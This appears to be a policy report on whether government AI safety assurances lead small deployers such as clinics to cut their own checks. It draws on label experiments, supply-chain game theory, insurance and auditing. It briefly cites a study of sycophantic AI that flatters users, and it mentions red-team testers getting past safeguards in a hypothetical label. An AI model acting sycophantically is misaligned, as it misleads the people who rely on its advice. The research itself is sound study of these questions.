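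Labels may also have little effect when people already trust the brand. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites the idea of a "trust tipping point", beyond which a system already seems so trustworthy that a label doesn't raise trust further. Many British businesses already trust software from established companies, so a certificate for one of those companies' AI models might change very little, while one for an unknown start-up could change a lot.

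People's trust in a certificate also depends on what it assesses. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) reports that participants gave almost no weight to certificates that companies issued for their own products. For high-risk uses, they found a certificate for the AI application itself more convincing than one for the development process or for the company's management of AI. This suggests that the external audits promised in the White House accord should reassure a clinic only moderately, because they assess AI companies' controls.

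Of the seals that Wischnewski and colleagues studied, participants least understood those for verification of the AI system, but wanted them most. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 experts and 15 lay people, in which the lay people were more positive about certification. After certification, the experts wanted monitoring tied to updates, while the lay people preferred an annual check. A vendor may change the model behind a chatbot several times a year, so a clinic reassured by an annual check could spend most of the year relying on a version that nobody had certified.

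### Stated trust and actual reliance

A change in people's trust ratings doesn't guarantee a change in what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about AI that flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Among 2,610 people, warnings that described this behavior or its effects slightly lowered trust in the AI and people's stated likelihood of using it again, but had only a limited effect on how much its advice swayed them. A certificate might similarly raise trust without making people much less careful.

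The wording of an assurance can also change general attitudes without affecting particular judgements. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Those who read the "trustworthy" version thought the technology would be easier to use and was more benevolent, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their judgements of three specific situations.

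People can rely on AI too much even when nobody has vouched for it. In an experiment described in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read game show transcripts and tried to spot lies with advice from an AI. Those who had a poor AI and weren't told so did worse than they would have alone, because they expected too much of AI in general. Their performance recovered once they learned how accurate the AI was. People with a good AI did better than they would have alone, whether or not they knew its accuracy.

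Unlike most of the label studies, the lie-detection experiment had right answers, so it could show that people trusted the AI too much, because they got more answers wrong. The studies by de Almeida and colleagues used a fictional system for screening job applications, which has no true accuracy, so they can't distinguish a justified increase in trust from an excessive one. The lie-detection experiment also suggests that an assurance that includes the AI's failure rate can make people more careful, since some of them start out too optimistic.

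Other people start out too worried about AI. In a simulated market for AI products, also presented at CHI in 2026, researchers varied the share of low-quality products and the amount of information disclosed, then compared participants' choices with those of an ideally rational buyer. People were less willing to adopt AI when quality was hidden, but partial disclosure could still help them choose better. These buyers had reason to fear picking a bad product, while the people in the lie-detection experiment weren't choosing a product and already had high expectations of AI. The same disclosure could therefore lead an anxious clinic to adopt a chatbot and an overconfident one to read more transcripts.

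### Why managers reacted differently to regulation

None of these experiments involved small organisations buying AI with their own money, and the tasks were far shorter than the months over which a clinic might let its checks lapse. Cuéllar and colleagues did survey managers, and found that news of AI regulation led them to give more weight to safety and plan less use of AI. This trade-off was sharper in smaller firms. Among the public, by contrast, the labels raised intentions to use AI and, in the bacteria experiment, lowered vigilance.

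The same reasoning can produce both reactions, because a rule that binds the manager's own firm makes a fault more expensive, while a certificate makes a fault seem less likely. In the worked model of the clinic, suppose that a new rule adds a $1,000,000 penalty for a missed fault, and that a certificate lowers the clinic's estimate of the chance of a fault from 20% to 10%.

| What the clinic hears about | Believed chance of a fault | Cost of a missed fault | Spent on checks | Expected cost of using the chatbot |
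|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | $1,000,000 | $46,100 | $66,100 |
| A rule | 20% | $2,000,000 | $59,900 | $79,900 |
| A certificate | 10% | $1,000,000 | $32,200 | $52,200 |
| A rule and a certificate | 10% | $2,000,000 | $46,100 | $66,100 |

With no news, a clinic that would save $70,000 uses the chatbot. If it hears only about the rule, it gives up the chatbot because the expected cost now exceeds the saving. A clinic that would save $100,000 keeps the chatbot and spends more on checks. Together, these clinics behave like the surveyed managers, with less adoption and more concern for safety. The certificate, by contrast, would lead a clinic that could save only $60,000 to adopt the chatbot, and it reduces checks at clinics that already use it.

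The rule and the certificate cancel out exactly here only because the rule doubles the cost of a fault and the certificate halves its perceived probability. But a study of an announcement containing both could find no change in checks even if each had a substantial effect. This example may also help to explain the sharper trade-off in smaller firms. Working out what a new rule requires could cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one, and the small firm has fewer uses of AI over which to spread that cost.

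Most of the assurances that a clinic now hears about come without such a rule or its penalty, because the White House accord and the British government's tests concern AI developers. The experiments with certificates are therefore probably the better guide to how the clinic will react, despite who took part in them. A manager who hears that the government has stepped in could still conclude that AI is more dangerous than it had seemed, and become more careful. Some of the surveyed managers may have reacted to the news of regulation for that reason, rather than because they feared a penalty.

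## Models of who invests in safety along the AI supply chain

A firm that builds a product on an AI model may do less safety work when the model gets safer, even if it knows exactly how safe the model is. In game-theoretic models of profit-seeking firms, the firm's response offsets anywhere from none to all of the safety gain, depending on the assumptions. These game-theoretic models leave out mistaken beliefs, so on their own they can't represent a clinic that misunderstands what a government tested.

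### A rule that makes the developer relax

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for one field, such as medicine. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue from the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either of them. In the model, a weak minimum for the specialist alone can make the product less safe than it would be with no rule.

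The simplest version of the game is in a preprint with the same title, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025). The developer moves first and brings safety to a level *b0*. The specialist sees this level and raises it to *b1*. Suppose the revenue is 4 × *b1* and the firms split it equally. The developer's work costs *b0*² and the specialist's costs (*b1* − *b0*)², so each further unit of safety costs a firm more than its last one did. The profits are then:

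Developer: 2 × *b1* − *b0*²

Specialist: 2 × *b1* − (*b1* − *b0*)²

One more unit of safety earns the specialist 2 and costs it 2 × (*b1* − *b0*), so the specialist stops once it has added 1. The developer can predict that *b1* will equal *b0* + 1, which makes its own profit 2 × (*b0* + 1) − *b0*². That profit is highest when *b0* is 1. Final safety is then 2, and each firm earns 3.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 1.8, which it already exceeds. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 1.8 however little the developer invests. If the developer invests nothing, it saves 1 in costs and loses only 0.4 in revenue, so its profit rises from 3 to 3.6. The specialist then has to make all the safety investment, but it still makes 0.36 and stays in the market, and final safety falls to 1.8.

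| Rule | Developer's safety (*b0*) | Specialist adds | Final safety (*b1*) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Specialist must reach 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 |

In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety. Below 1.5, the developer would lose too much revenue by investing nothing, so it still invests. Above 2, the rule makes the product safer, but the specialist pays for it. At 2.5, the developer invests just enough to keep the specialist from leaving the market, and the specialist makes no profit.

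Laufer and colleagues proved that, in this version of the game, some weak rule will backfire for any revenue split that gives both firms a share. This happens because a minimum just below the level the firms would have reached anyway costs the developer almost no revenue but lets it pass work to the specialist. The 2026 paper extends the proof to firms that also invest in performance. The extended proof covers every such game in which costs take this squared form and the firms would invest in both safety and performance without a rule.

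The example fixes each firm's share at half, but Laufer and colleagues also let the firms bargain over the split once they know the rule. Under three methods of bargaining, a narrow range of rules still backfired, with modest losses of safety. Likewise, if the firms in the example chose the split that maximized their combined profit, a minimum of 1.8 would still lower safety to 1.8, but a minimum of 1.7 would no longer do harm.

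These proofs show that backfiring can happen, but Laufer and colleagues are clear that they didn't measure any real firm or law. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the mechanism to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who might then relax their own quality controls.

In Laufer's game, the rule applies to the firm closer to the customer, and the developer relaxes. A clinic that cuts its checks after a government tests a model is the opposite case, so the result is not evidence that deployers relax when developers do more. The same game can be used to examine that case, though.

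### When the developer does more

Suppose a government standard makes the developer raise *b0* from 1 to 1.5. The specialist still earns 2 from each further unit of safety, so it still adds 1. Final safety therefore rises from 2 to 2.5 (last row of the table), the full amount of the developer's increase. Laufer and colleagues also found that rules on the developer alone never backfire.

This result depends on revenue rising in a straight line, so that customers pay as much to go from good to excellent as from dangerous to acceptable. They probably pay less for later improvements. Laufer and colleagues' second preprint (2025) leaves to future research the case where revenue levels off, but a simple version is easy to work out.

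Let the specialist's revenue be 2 × ln(*b1*), where ln is the natural logarithm. One more unit of safety is then worth 2/*b1*, which shrinks as safety rises. If *b0* is 0, the specialist adds 1. If *b0* is 1, it stops when 2/*b1* equals 2 × (*b1* − 1), which happens when *b1* is about 1.62, so it adds only 0.62. The developer's full unit therefore raises the product's safety only from 1 to 1.62, and 38% of the gain is lost. About 20% of a second unit from the developer would be lost, because the specialist would have less effort left to withdraw.

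With these numbers, the specialist would lose 1 when *b0* is 0, so the example assumes that it also gets a fixed income of at least 1 from the product. Without any fixed income, it would stay out of the market until *b0* reached about 0.57. The developer's safety work would then both bring a new product to market and crowd out some of the specialist's effort.

More generally, let *v* be how fast the value of another unit of safety falls as safety rises, and *c* how fast the cost of another unit of effort rises as the firm does more. For a small improvement by the developer, the share that the specialist gives back is:

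*v* / (*v* + *c*)

If revenue is linear, *v* is zero and none of the gain is lost. If each unit of effort costs the same as the last, *c* is zero and the specialist offsets the entire gain, which is why the clinic in the earlier single-deployer model had an offset of 100%.

Real deployers probably fall in between. A clinic can hire an outside tester for a second day at about the price of the first, so *c* is small and crowding out could be large. If the only person who can read transcripts is a nurse with two spare hours a week, a third hour would take time from patients. In that case *c* is large, and the nurse may keep spending two hours on transcripts even after the model improves.

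A safer model can also lead a specialist to put more effort into safety. Suppose a hospital will pay 3 for a product, but only if its safety reaches 2. If *b0* is 0, the specialist would have to spend 4 to reach that level, which is more than the hospital will pay, so it makes no effort. If the developer raises *b0* to 1, the specialist needs to spend only 1, so its effort rises from 0 to 1. If the developer then raises *b0* to 1.5, the specialist cuts its effort to 0.5. An improvement to the model can therefore increase the specialist's effort if it makes the contract profitable, but can reduce it if the contract was already profitable.

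### Firms that aim for a target

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) comes closest to modelling the question directly. In the paper, a developer sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The model might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency bears the cost of such accidents, but the developer still has a reason to prevent them, because agencies will pay more for a safer model. The developer chooses how much safety training to do and bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add.

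The agencies add training until one more unit would cost more than the accidents it would prevent. Since Tsoy assumes that each unit costs the same, every agency has a fixed target for total safety and makes up whatever the developer hasn't supplied. Any increase in the developer's contribution reduces the agencies' contribution by the same amount, until the agencies contribute nothing.

For example, suppose each agency's target is 100 units of useful training data. The developer's data are less relevant to travel bookings, so they count only as their square root. If the developer collects 2,500 units, they are worth 50 to each agency, and the agency adds 50. An audit rule then makes the developer collect 6,400 units, which are worth 80. Each agency now adds 20, and the chatbots are exactly as safe as before. The rule starts to make them safer only when it requires more than 10,000 units.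 (The numbers are invented, but the rule for combining the two kinds of data is a case of Tsoy's.)

Tsoy finds that a moderate rule of this kind can still raise the industry's profits, because the developer does safety work once that every agency would otherwise do separately. Tsoy's main measure of welfare, which also includes consumers' gains from cheaper products, can rise too, but it doesn't directly include the harm accidents do to consumers. A regulator could therefore report a real economic benefit from auditing developers even if travel agencies' customers were no safer.

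Crowding out ends once the developer's safety work alone exceeds the target. This is more likely when many firms use the same model, since the developer's return on safety work grows with the number of customers who benefit from it. The largest AI companies have many customers, so some small firms may already be adding no safety work of their own. Further improvements to the model would then reach those firms' customers in full.

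Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy finds that weak rules on the firms closer to the customer never backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. A more specific explanation is that Tsoy's agencies always make up any shortfall, so a minimum below their target doesn't change what they do and gives the developer no new opportunity to pass on work. In Laufer's simple game, the specialist adds 1 whatever the developer does, and makes up a larger shortfall only if a rule forces it to.

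Tsoy's result also depends on firms being identical and on errors becoming steadily rarer with more training. These assumptions may suit toxic language or unqualified advice, but Tsoy doesn't apply the model to catastrophic risks. If nobody can fix a fault in one clinic's patient records by adding training data, the developer's work won't replace the clinic's checks, so the clinic has no good reason to cut them.

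### Users who stop checking

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, define trust as checking less often, which makes their users' behaviour easy to compare with deployers' own checks. Users and developers meet repeatedly. Each developer builds either safe AI, at extra cost, or unsafe AI, for which it pays a penalty. The government appears only as this penalty. Users can follow one of five strategies:

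- use the AI every time and never check it
- never use it
- try it, check every time, and continue only while it is safe
- do the same until it has been safe several times in a row, and then check only occasionally
- do the same until it has been *unsafe* several times in a row, and then stop using it and check only occasionally whether it has improved

In the main simulations, a user who becomes trusting after three safe rounds checks an average of 4.75 times in ten rounds, instead of ten times. Users and developers gradually copy the most successful strategies in their own group. In a separate set of simulations, they learn from their own experience instead.

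A few users who check can protect everyone else. With a weak penalty of 0.1, a developer of safe AI earns 3.5 a round. A developer of unsafe AI earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks, but an average of only 0.39 from one who checks, because that user stops after the first of ten rounds. If everyone at least tries the AI, building unsafe AI earns more only when more than about 89% of users never check. A clinic that reads its chatbot's transcripts therefore gives some protection to clinics that don't, but isn't paid for it.

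Bashir and colleagues found that the population could settle into any of three stable states. Users may avoid AI because it is unsafe, widely use safe AI, or widely use unsafe AI. The third state lasts only if unsafe AI is still better for users than no AI and the penalty is smaller than the extra cost of safety.

The cost of checking strongly affects the outcome. With the weak penalty and a low checking cost, developers settled on safe AI. When a check cost 0.5, an eighth of what safe AI was worth to a user, safety rose and fell in cycles. Users stopped checking once AI had become safe, developers switched to unsafe AI, and users started checking again. When a check cost 1, many users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe AI, and users then abandoned it. Safe AI survived higher checking costs in the simulations where users learned from experience, because they kept trying different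 strategies and some of them always checked.

If the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety, users who never check can become dominant without making AI less safe. This crowding out is harmless because developers are responding to the penalty and no longer need users to watch them. In the model by Bashir and colleagues, users need to remain at least partly vigilant only when the penalty is too weak, although the paper concludes that they must do so without stating this condition.

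The model assumes that developers pay the penalty for unsafe AI even when no user checks. Real authorities may learn about a fault only because a deployer noticed and reported it, which is a better argument for vigilance than the model itself provides. Suppose safe development costs 0.5 and the penalty is 1, but the authorities catch only 30% of unsafe developers once users have stopped checking. The expected penalty is then 0.3, less than the cost of safe development, so unsafe AI becomes profitable again. A strong penalty could therefore undermine itself by making users feel that they no longer need to check.

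The model is also about penalties rather than assurances, and it includes no government announcement that an AI system has been tested. Users find out whether the AI is safe by checking it, and their checks are always accurate. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge leaving out differences between what users and developers know, and differences in how well users can check.

### Adding a mistake about scope

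The specialist in Laufer's game sees exactly how safe the developer's model is, and Tsoy's agencies know how much training the developer has done. Both models also treat safety as a single quantity, so a unit from the developer can replace a unit from anyone else. This greatly simplifies cases like Laufer's own example in Fast Company Middle East, software that summarises doctors' notes, where the developer and the medical software company can't easily do each other's safety work. The developer handles general training, evaluation and safeguards, while the medical software company has to validate the product in clinical use, arrange human review and monitor errors.

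None of the models therefore includes the mistake that matters most for government assurances, believing that a test covered hazards it didn't. This mistake is easy to add to the example with logarithmic revenue. Suppose the specialist hears about a government test and believes that *b0* has risen from 0 to 1, but the test covered only hazards that don't affect its product, so *b0* is still 0 for that product. The specialist cuts its effort from 1 to 0.62, and final safety falls from 1 to 0.62. With straight-line revenue, the same mistake would do no harm, because the specialist would add 1 whatever it believed.

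The less a firm cuts its own safety contribution in response to a gain from the developer, the more it can overestimate that gain without making its product less safe than before. The specialist with logarithmic revenue offsets 38% of a one-unit gain, so if it believes in a gain of that size, its product becomes less safe only if less than 38% of the gain is real for its own use. Tsoy's agencies offset the whole gain, so any overestimate reduces safety. If they think the developer's contribution has risen from 50 to 80 when it has really risen to 70, they add 20 and end up with 90 instead of 100.

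The specialist in these examples is more like the company that sold the clinic its chatbot than like the clinic. That vendor may cut its testing because the developer has improved the model, and the clinic may then cut its checks because the vendor's product seems safer. If each one's cuts offset 38% of the improvement that reached it, only about 38% of the original gain (0.62 × 0.62) would reach patients, even if both had judged the improvement correctly.

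## Designing assurances that do not reassure falsely

The most promising way to prevent false reassurance is probably to make an assurance valid only after the deployer has run a short test of its own. Clearer labels cost less, but similar labels on food and dietary supplements have had little effect on people. Nobody seems to have tried either approach with organisations that deploy AI, though a trial with about 1,200 small firms could test the labels.

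### Stating what the testers left out

A manager may wrongly assume that a government test of hacking ability also covered medical advice. The obvious remedy is to state the scope on the assurance: the hazards tested, the model version, the test date and the main hazards not tested. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake an audit's limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai's company sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the shoppers who thought the meat inspection mark covered salmonella made a similar mistake.

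The untested hazards probably matter more than the tested ones. A clinic's manager could read "tested for help with cyberattacks" and assume patient records were safe. The British experiment by de Almeida and colleagues suggested that people can use information about what is missing. But that information has to be prominent. Nobody working on Grenfell Tower studied the cladding certificate's warning that panels in other colours might perform differently.

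No list of untested hazards can be complete. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) notes that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings. A long list would also defeat the purpose of a label. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues showed 16 practitioners prototype AI labels modelled on the EU's energy labels. The practitioners liked the simplicity, and one said the label helped them decide immediately. Some misunderstandings still arose, although 11 of the 16 rated themselves as AI engineers or experts.

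Some advocates want an even simpler assurance. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, the newsletter fathomai gives the UL mark on a toaster as an example of the kind of signal AI lacks. The mark shows that an independent laboratory has tested the toaster. A laboratory can test nearly everything that matters to the buyer because a toaster does the same job in every kitchen. But the answers from a clinic's chatbot depend on the clinic's own documents and settings, which no laboratory has seen.

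An assurance also needs an expiry date, and it should lapse earlier if the model changes. Desai describes a new scheme that retests AI agents every quarter. Frequent retesting is expensive, though, and a clinic can't tell whether an assurance has lapsed unless the vendor discloses which model version the chatbot runs on.

### Disclaimers on dietary supplements

American law lets makers of dietary supplements claim that a product "supports" a bodily function if they add a disclaimer that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not meant to treat any disease. The disclaimer is close to a "not tested" line on an AI label.

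The disclaimer on supplements doesn't seem to work well. In an experiment published in 2007, Tonya Dodge and Annette Kaufman found that it made no clear difference to how safe or effective people thought a supplement was. In a 2015 review in *Health Affairs*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues concluded that such disclaimers do not reliably convey what they are meant to.

Supplement disclaimers are usually in small print beside a much larger claim, and they include no instructions for the buyer. A label with instructions for a clinic to test a chatbot's medical answers would at least provide a next step. But rewording the safe-handling instructions on meat made little difference to how people cooked, so better wording alone probably won't fix the problem.

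### Grades and levels

A plain seal encourages people to see a product as either safe or unsafe. Grades could show that one product is better than another without suggesting that either is free of risk. The best-known example comes from Los Angeles County, which in January 1998 began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurant hygiene grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant with an A also earned about 5% more than it would have with a B, whereas hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue before the grades. Because inspectors might have become more generous, Jin and Leslie also checked hospital records and found that admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading, and the 20% figure came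 up in most of the debates that researchers could find.

The figure has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader relied on it when planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, as they report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that hospital admissions vary too much from year to year to easily show even a 20% effect, so they went back to the Los Angeles data to see how the original study had detected one.

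The state's largest salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years before Los Angeles introduced the grades, so illness in the region was already falling back to normal. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern California counties and found almost the same drop in illness, though those counties had not changed their grading. When they used a fuller statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles was no longer distinguishable from zero. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue.

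Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall compared with central and northern California. They conceded that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, but admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994, four years before the grades were introduced, so the outbreak is the better explanation.

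Evidence on whether New York City's restaurant hygiene grades reduce food poisoning is mixed. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) found no discernible fall in food poisoning after the city introduced grades in 2010. A later study with more years of data found that salmonella infections fell 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, though its author cautions that this is only an association (University of Minnesota School of Public Health, *Letter Grade Program Linked to Declines in Salmonella Infections*).

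Ho also found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, so diners could learn almost nothing from the grade. In New York, a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later, and the city moved inspectors away from more serious hazards to settle disputes over grades. AI grades could have the same problems, particularly if developers choose and pay the graders.

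Singapore's labelling scheme for connected devices, such as routers and cameras, has four levels that show how thoroughly a product has been checked. At the first level, the manufacturer declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as having no shared default password. The second adds requirements for secure design. At the third, an approved laboratory analyses the software, and at the fourth, its staff try to break in. The label is valid for as long as the manufacturer supplies security updates, up to three years.

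This approach suits AI better than letter grades do, because a low level suggests that the deployer still has a lot to check. Small firms may not notice the difference between levels, though. In Pye Tait's survey on Cyber Essentials, the smallest firms cut their supplier checks almost as much for the self-assessed certificate as for the independently tested one. Levels also don't stop deployers from misreading what an assurance covers. A model could reach the top level for resistance to misuse even if nobody had checked its medical advice.

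### A short test before the assurance counts

One option for deployers that do no checks is an assurance that becomes valid only once they have run a short test on their own system. The clinic's manager might ask the chatbot 20 real patient questions, check the answers and record the results.

The evidence for this is indirect but reasonably good. Firms that had to examine their own computers to get Cyber Essentials certification often found weaknesses they hadn't known about, and the updated sepsis model needed different cutoffs at different hospitals. In both cases, someone had to look at the organisation's own setup to find the weaknesses or the right cutoffs.

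A short test will mostly catch common faults. If the chatbot gets one question in 20 wrong, a test with 20 typical questions has a 64% chance of finding at least one error. If it gets one in 200 wrong, the chance is 10%. The clinic would still need someone to read transcripts, but a manager whose chatbot had passed the test might see less need for that. Difficult questions would find more errors, so the vendor or a medical association could supply a list of them for clinics to adapt.

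Some managers would also tick the box without running the test. Requiring them to submit the answers would make this harder, but someone would have to read them. For a clinic whose chatbot only gives opening hours, even an hour of testing might be more than the risk justifies.

The label below combines a stated scope, an expiry date and a local test. The model and the results are invented.

An assurance for a hypothetical Model X, version 4.1, could report that a government test in October 2026 covered help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that testers got past the model's safeguards in 6 of 50 attempts. It would list medical advice, everyday mistakes and leaks of the deployer's records as untested. It would not be valid until the deployer had asked the model 20 questions from its own work and checked every answer, and it would expire on 30 April 2027 or when the version changed.

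The label includes a failure rate because people in the lie-detection experiment relied less on a poor AI once they knew how accurate it was. The rate could still confuse a clinic, because it comes from attempts to get round safeguards against weapons, which have little to do with how well the chatbot answers patients.

### Duties on both sides

Governments could instead set minimum duties for deployers by law, as the EU plans to do for high-risk systems. Developers would also need duties, because in the game by Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule for the specialist alone can lead the developer to do less. Such duties don't depend on how a manager interprets a label. But they take time and money, and the American managers who read about regulation planned to use less AI.

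A duty also has to cover the right cases. Under a 2021 New York City law, employers must have hiring software audited for bias, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law's scope was apparently too narrow to change much. Employers largely decided for themselves whether the law applied to their software. Lucas Wright and colleagues reported in 2024 that only 18 of the 391 employers they examined had posted an audit. A small clinic would find it even easier to decide that a rule didn't apply to it.

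### Legal protection and liability

A government could reward certification with a safe harbour, which protects certified products, or the firms that use them, from some lawsuits. In 2024 NTIA, a US government agency, discussed safe harbours for AI in *Liability rules and standards* and noted that the national cybersecurity strategy had recommended them alongside new liability rules.

American law already ties medical device manufacturers' legal protection partly to the depth of the government's review. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally can't sue a manufacturer under state law over the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's most demanding review. It had earlier allowed such lawsuits over devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which most AI devices use. This approach is sensible, but the rulings concern manufacturers and don't settle how much a hospital should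 check.

Protecting deployers could easily do harm. In the worked model of the clinic, suppose a certified chatbot has a 10% chance of a serious fault, the clinic knows this, and the clinic's $1,000,000 loss is compensation it would have to pay.

| The clinic's legal position | Its loss from a missed fault | Spent on checks | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $1,000,000 | $32,200 | 2% |
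| Protected from half the loss | $500,000 | $18,300 | 4% |
| Protected from 80% of the loss | $200,000 | $0 | 10% |
| Protected from half, but only if it spends $46,100 on checks | $500,000 | $46,100 | 1% |
| Also liable for $3,000,000 of other harm to patients | $4,000,000 | $59,900 | 0.5% |

Before the certificate, the chance of a fault was 20% and residual risk was 2%. Protecting the clinic unconditionally from half the loss therefore leaves patients in more danger than if nobody had improved the chatbot. Making the protection conditional on checks works much better. The clinic's expected cost is then $51,100 if it does the required checks and $52,200 if it forgoes the protection, so it does the checks. But patients who are harmed anyway get less compensation, and a court would have to establish whether the checks were genuine.

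Leaving the clinic fully liable has a different weakness, because the clinic may be unable to pay. A clinic with only $300,000 to lose would spend about $8,100 on checks and accept a residual risk of 6.7%. Insurance would ensure that patients got compensation, but a fully insured clinic would have no financial reason to check unless its insurer required checks.

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm despite this *moral hazard*, the loss of care that comes from having cover, when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses lower risk more than the lost care raises it. The insurer can make the clinic pay part of each claim, charge careless clinics more, or refuse to cover clinics that don't read transcripts. If it required the checks that an unprotected clinic with enough money would choose, residual risk would fall from 6.7% to 2%.

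Trout doubts that insurance can do much about small risks and accidents that harm a firm's own customers, because firms already have a commercial reason to prevent these. Trout sees more potential in insuring against catastrophes that harm outsiders, and recommends making such insurance compulsory for a few major AI developers. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the article.) A clinic's patients are its customers, but they may never learn that a chatbot's advice harmed them, so the commercial pressure on the clinic is probably weaker than usual. Even so, an insurer is unlikely to inspect a six-person clinic closely if the premium is only a few thousand dollars.

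Insurers can also accept paperwork as sufficient. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, suggests in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that insurers could require audits before covering businesses that depend on AI. An insurer could also ask for the results of the clinic's own test, so that the audit does not become just a regulatory licence.

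### Who audits the auditors

An assurance with a clear scope is still misleading if the auditor was careless or biased. The White House accord calls for outside assessments, but Desai points out that it does not define who may do them or what counts as independent. A developer could therefore keep its promise by hiring either a demanding auditor or the firm that designed its controls.

Other auditors have also asked for rules. An executive at the audit firm A-LIGN argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The executive also leads a group that wants to make AI auditing a recognised profession, according to A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025). Established audit firms would profit from rules that kept out cheaper competitors,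 but they are probably right that developers will favour lenient auditors if nothing stops them, since lax issuers of website seals seem to have attracted worse sites.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes how auditors in other fields have been compromised because the companies they audited chose, paid or employed them. AI assessors are particularly exposed to this because many are small and could easily come to depend on a few AI companies for income, according to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*.

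The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so that developers could no longer choose a friendly auditor. Fees from developers that opt in would fund the system.

Good evidence for this idea comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The share of factories that auditors falsely reported as meeting the pollution standard fell by 80%, and the factories polluted less. Rechecking AI audits would be harder, because smoke is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. Developers that expected a bad result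 could also decline to opt in.

Better auditors would not stop deployers from misreading the scope of an audit, and could make the consequences worse. A clinic that trusts an accredited auditor more than a developer's own claims may cut its checks further, even though the auditor never assessed the system's medical advice.

### Publishing results

If the government keeps a test secret, deployers can't judge its scope and outsiders can't tell whether officials treated every company fairly. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that the lawsuit over the federal testing framework came with allegations that secrecy could hide corruption. Concern about political influence has grown since the White House asked the federal testing centre's staff to report to it informally, a request described in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

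The security case for withholding information is strongest for test questions, because developers could train their models to pass them, and for unfixed faults, because attackers could exploit them. Developers might also withdraw from a voluntary programme if it published embarrassing results.

Most of the information a clinic needs is much less sensitive. A government could publish the hazards it tested, the model version, the date and what it didn't test, much as schools publish a syllabus but keep the exam questions secret. It could also publish faults once the developer had fixed them, as OpenAI did with the flaws that federal testers found in ChatGPT Agent. Attackers would learn a little about the government's priorities, but they could already guess most of it.

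Outsiders could also check the secret part of the benchmark without it being published. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, whose staff already do classified work and whose contracts restrict them from working for AI companies. Their involvement would add some time and expense but make the benchmark more credible. A clinic would still need the published scope to know whether the benchmark was relevant.

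### A trial with small firms

Researchers could test label designs by recruiting small firms that have already decided to buy an AI tool, such as a customer service chatbot. Every firm would choose from the same tools at the same prices. One group would see no assurance, another a plain seal that reads "Tested by the government", and the third a label that states the scope of the government's testing. The researchers would offer every firm a free half-hour test of its chosen tool and record which firms completed it.

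If half of the firms with no assurance run the test, a study would need about 385 firms per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Three groups would require 1,155 firms, or about 1,450 if a fifth dropped out. Detecting a smaller fall, from 50% to 45%, would take about 1,560 firms per group.

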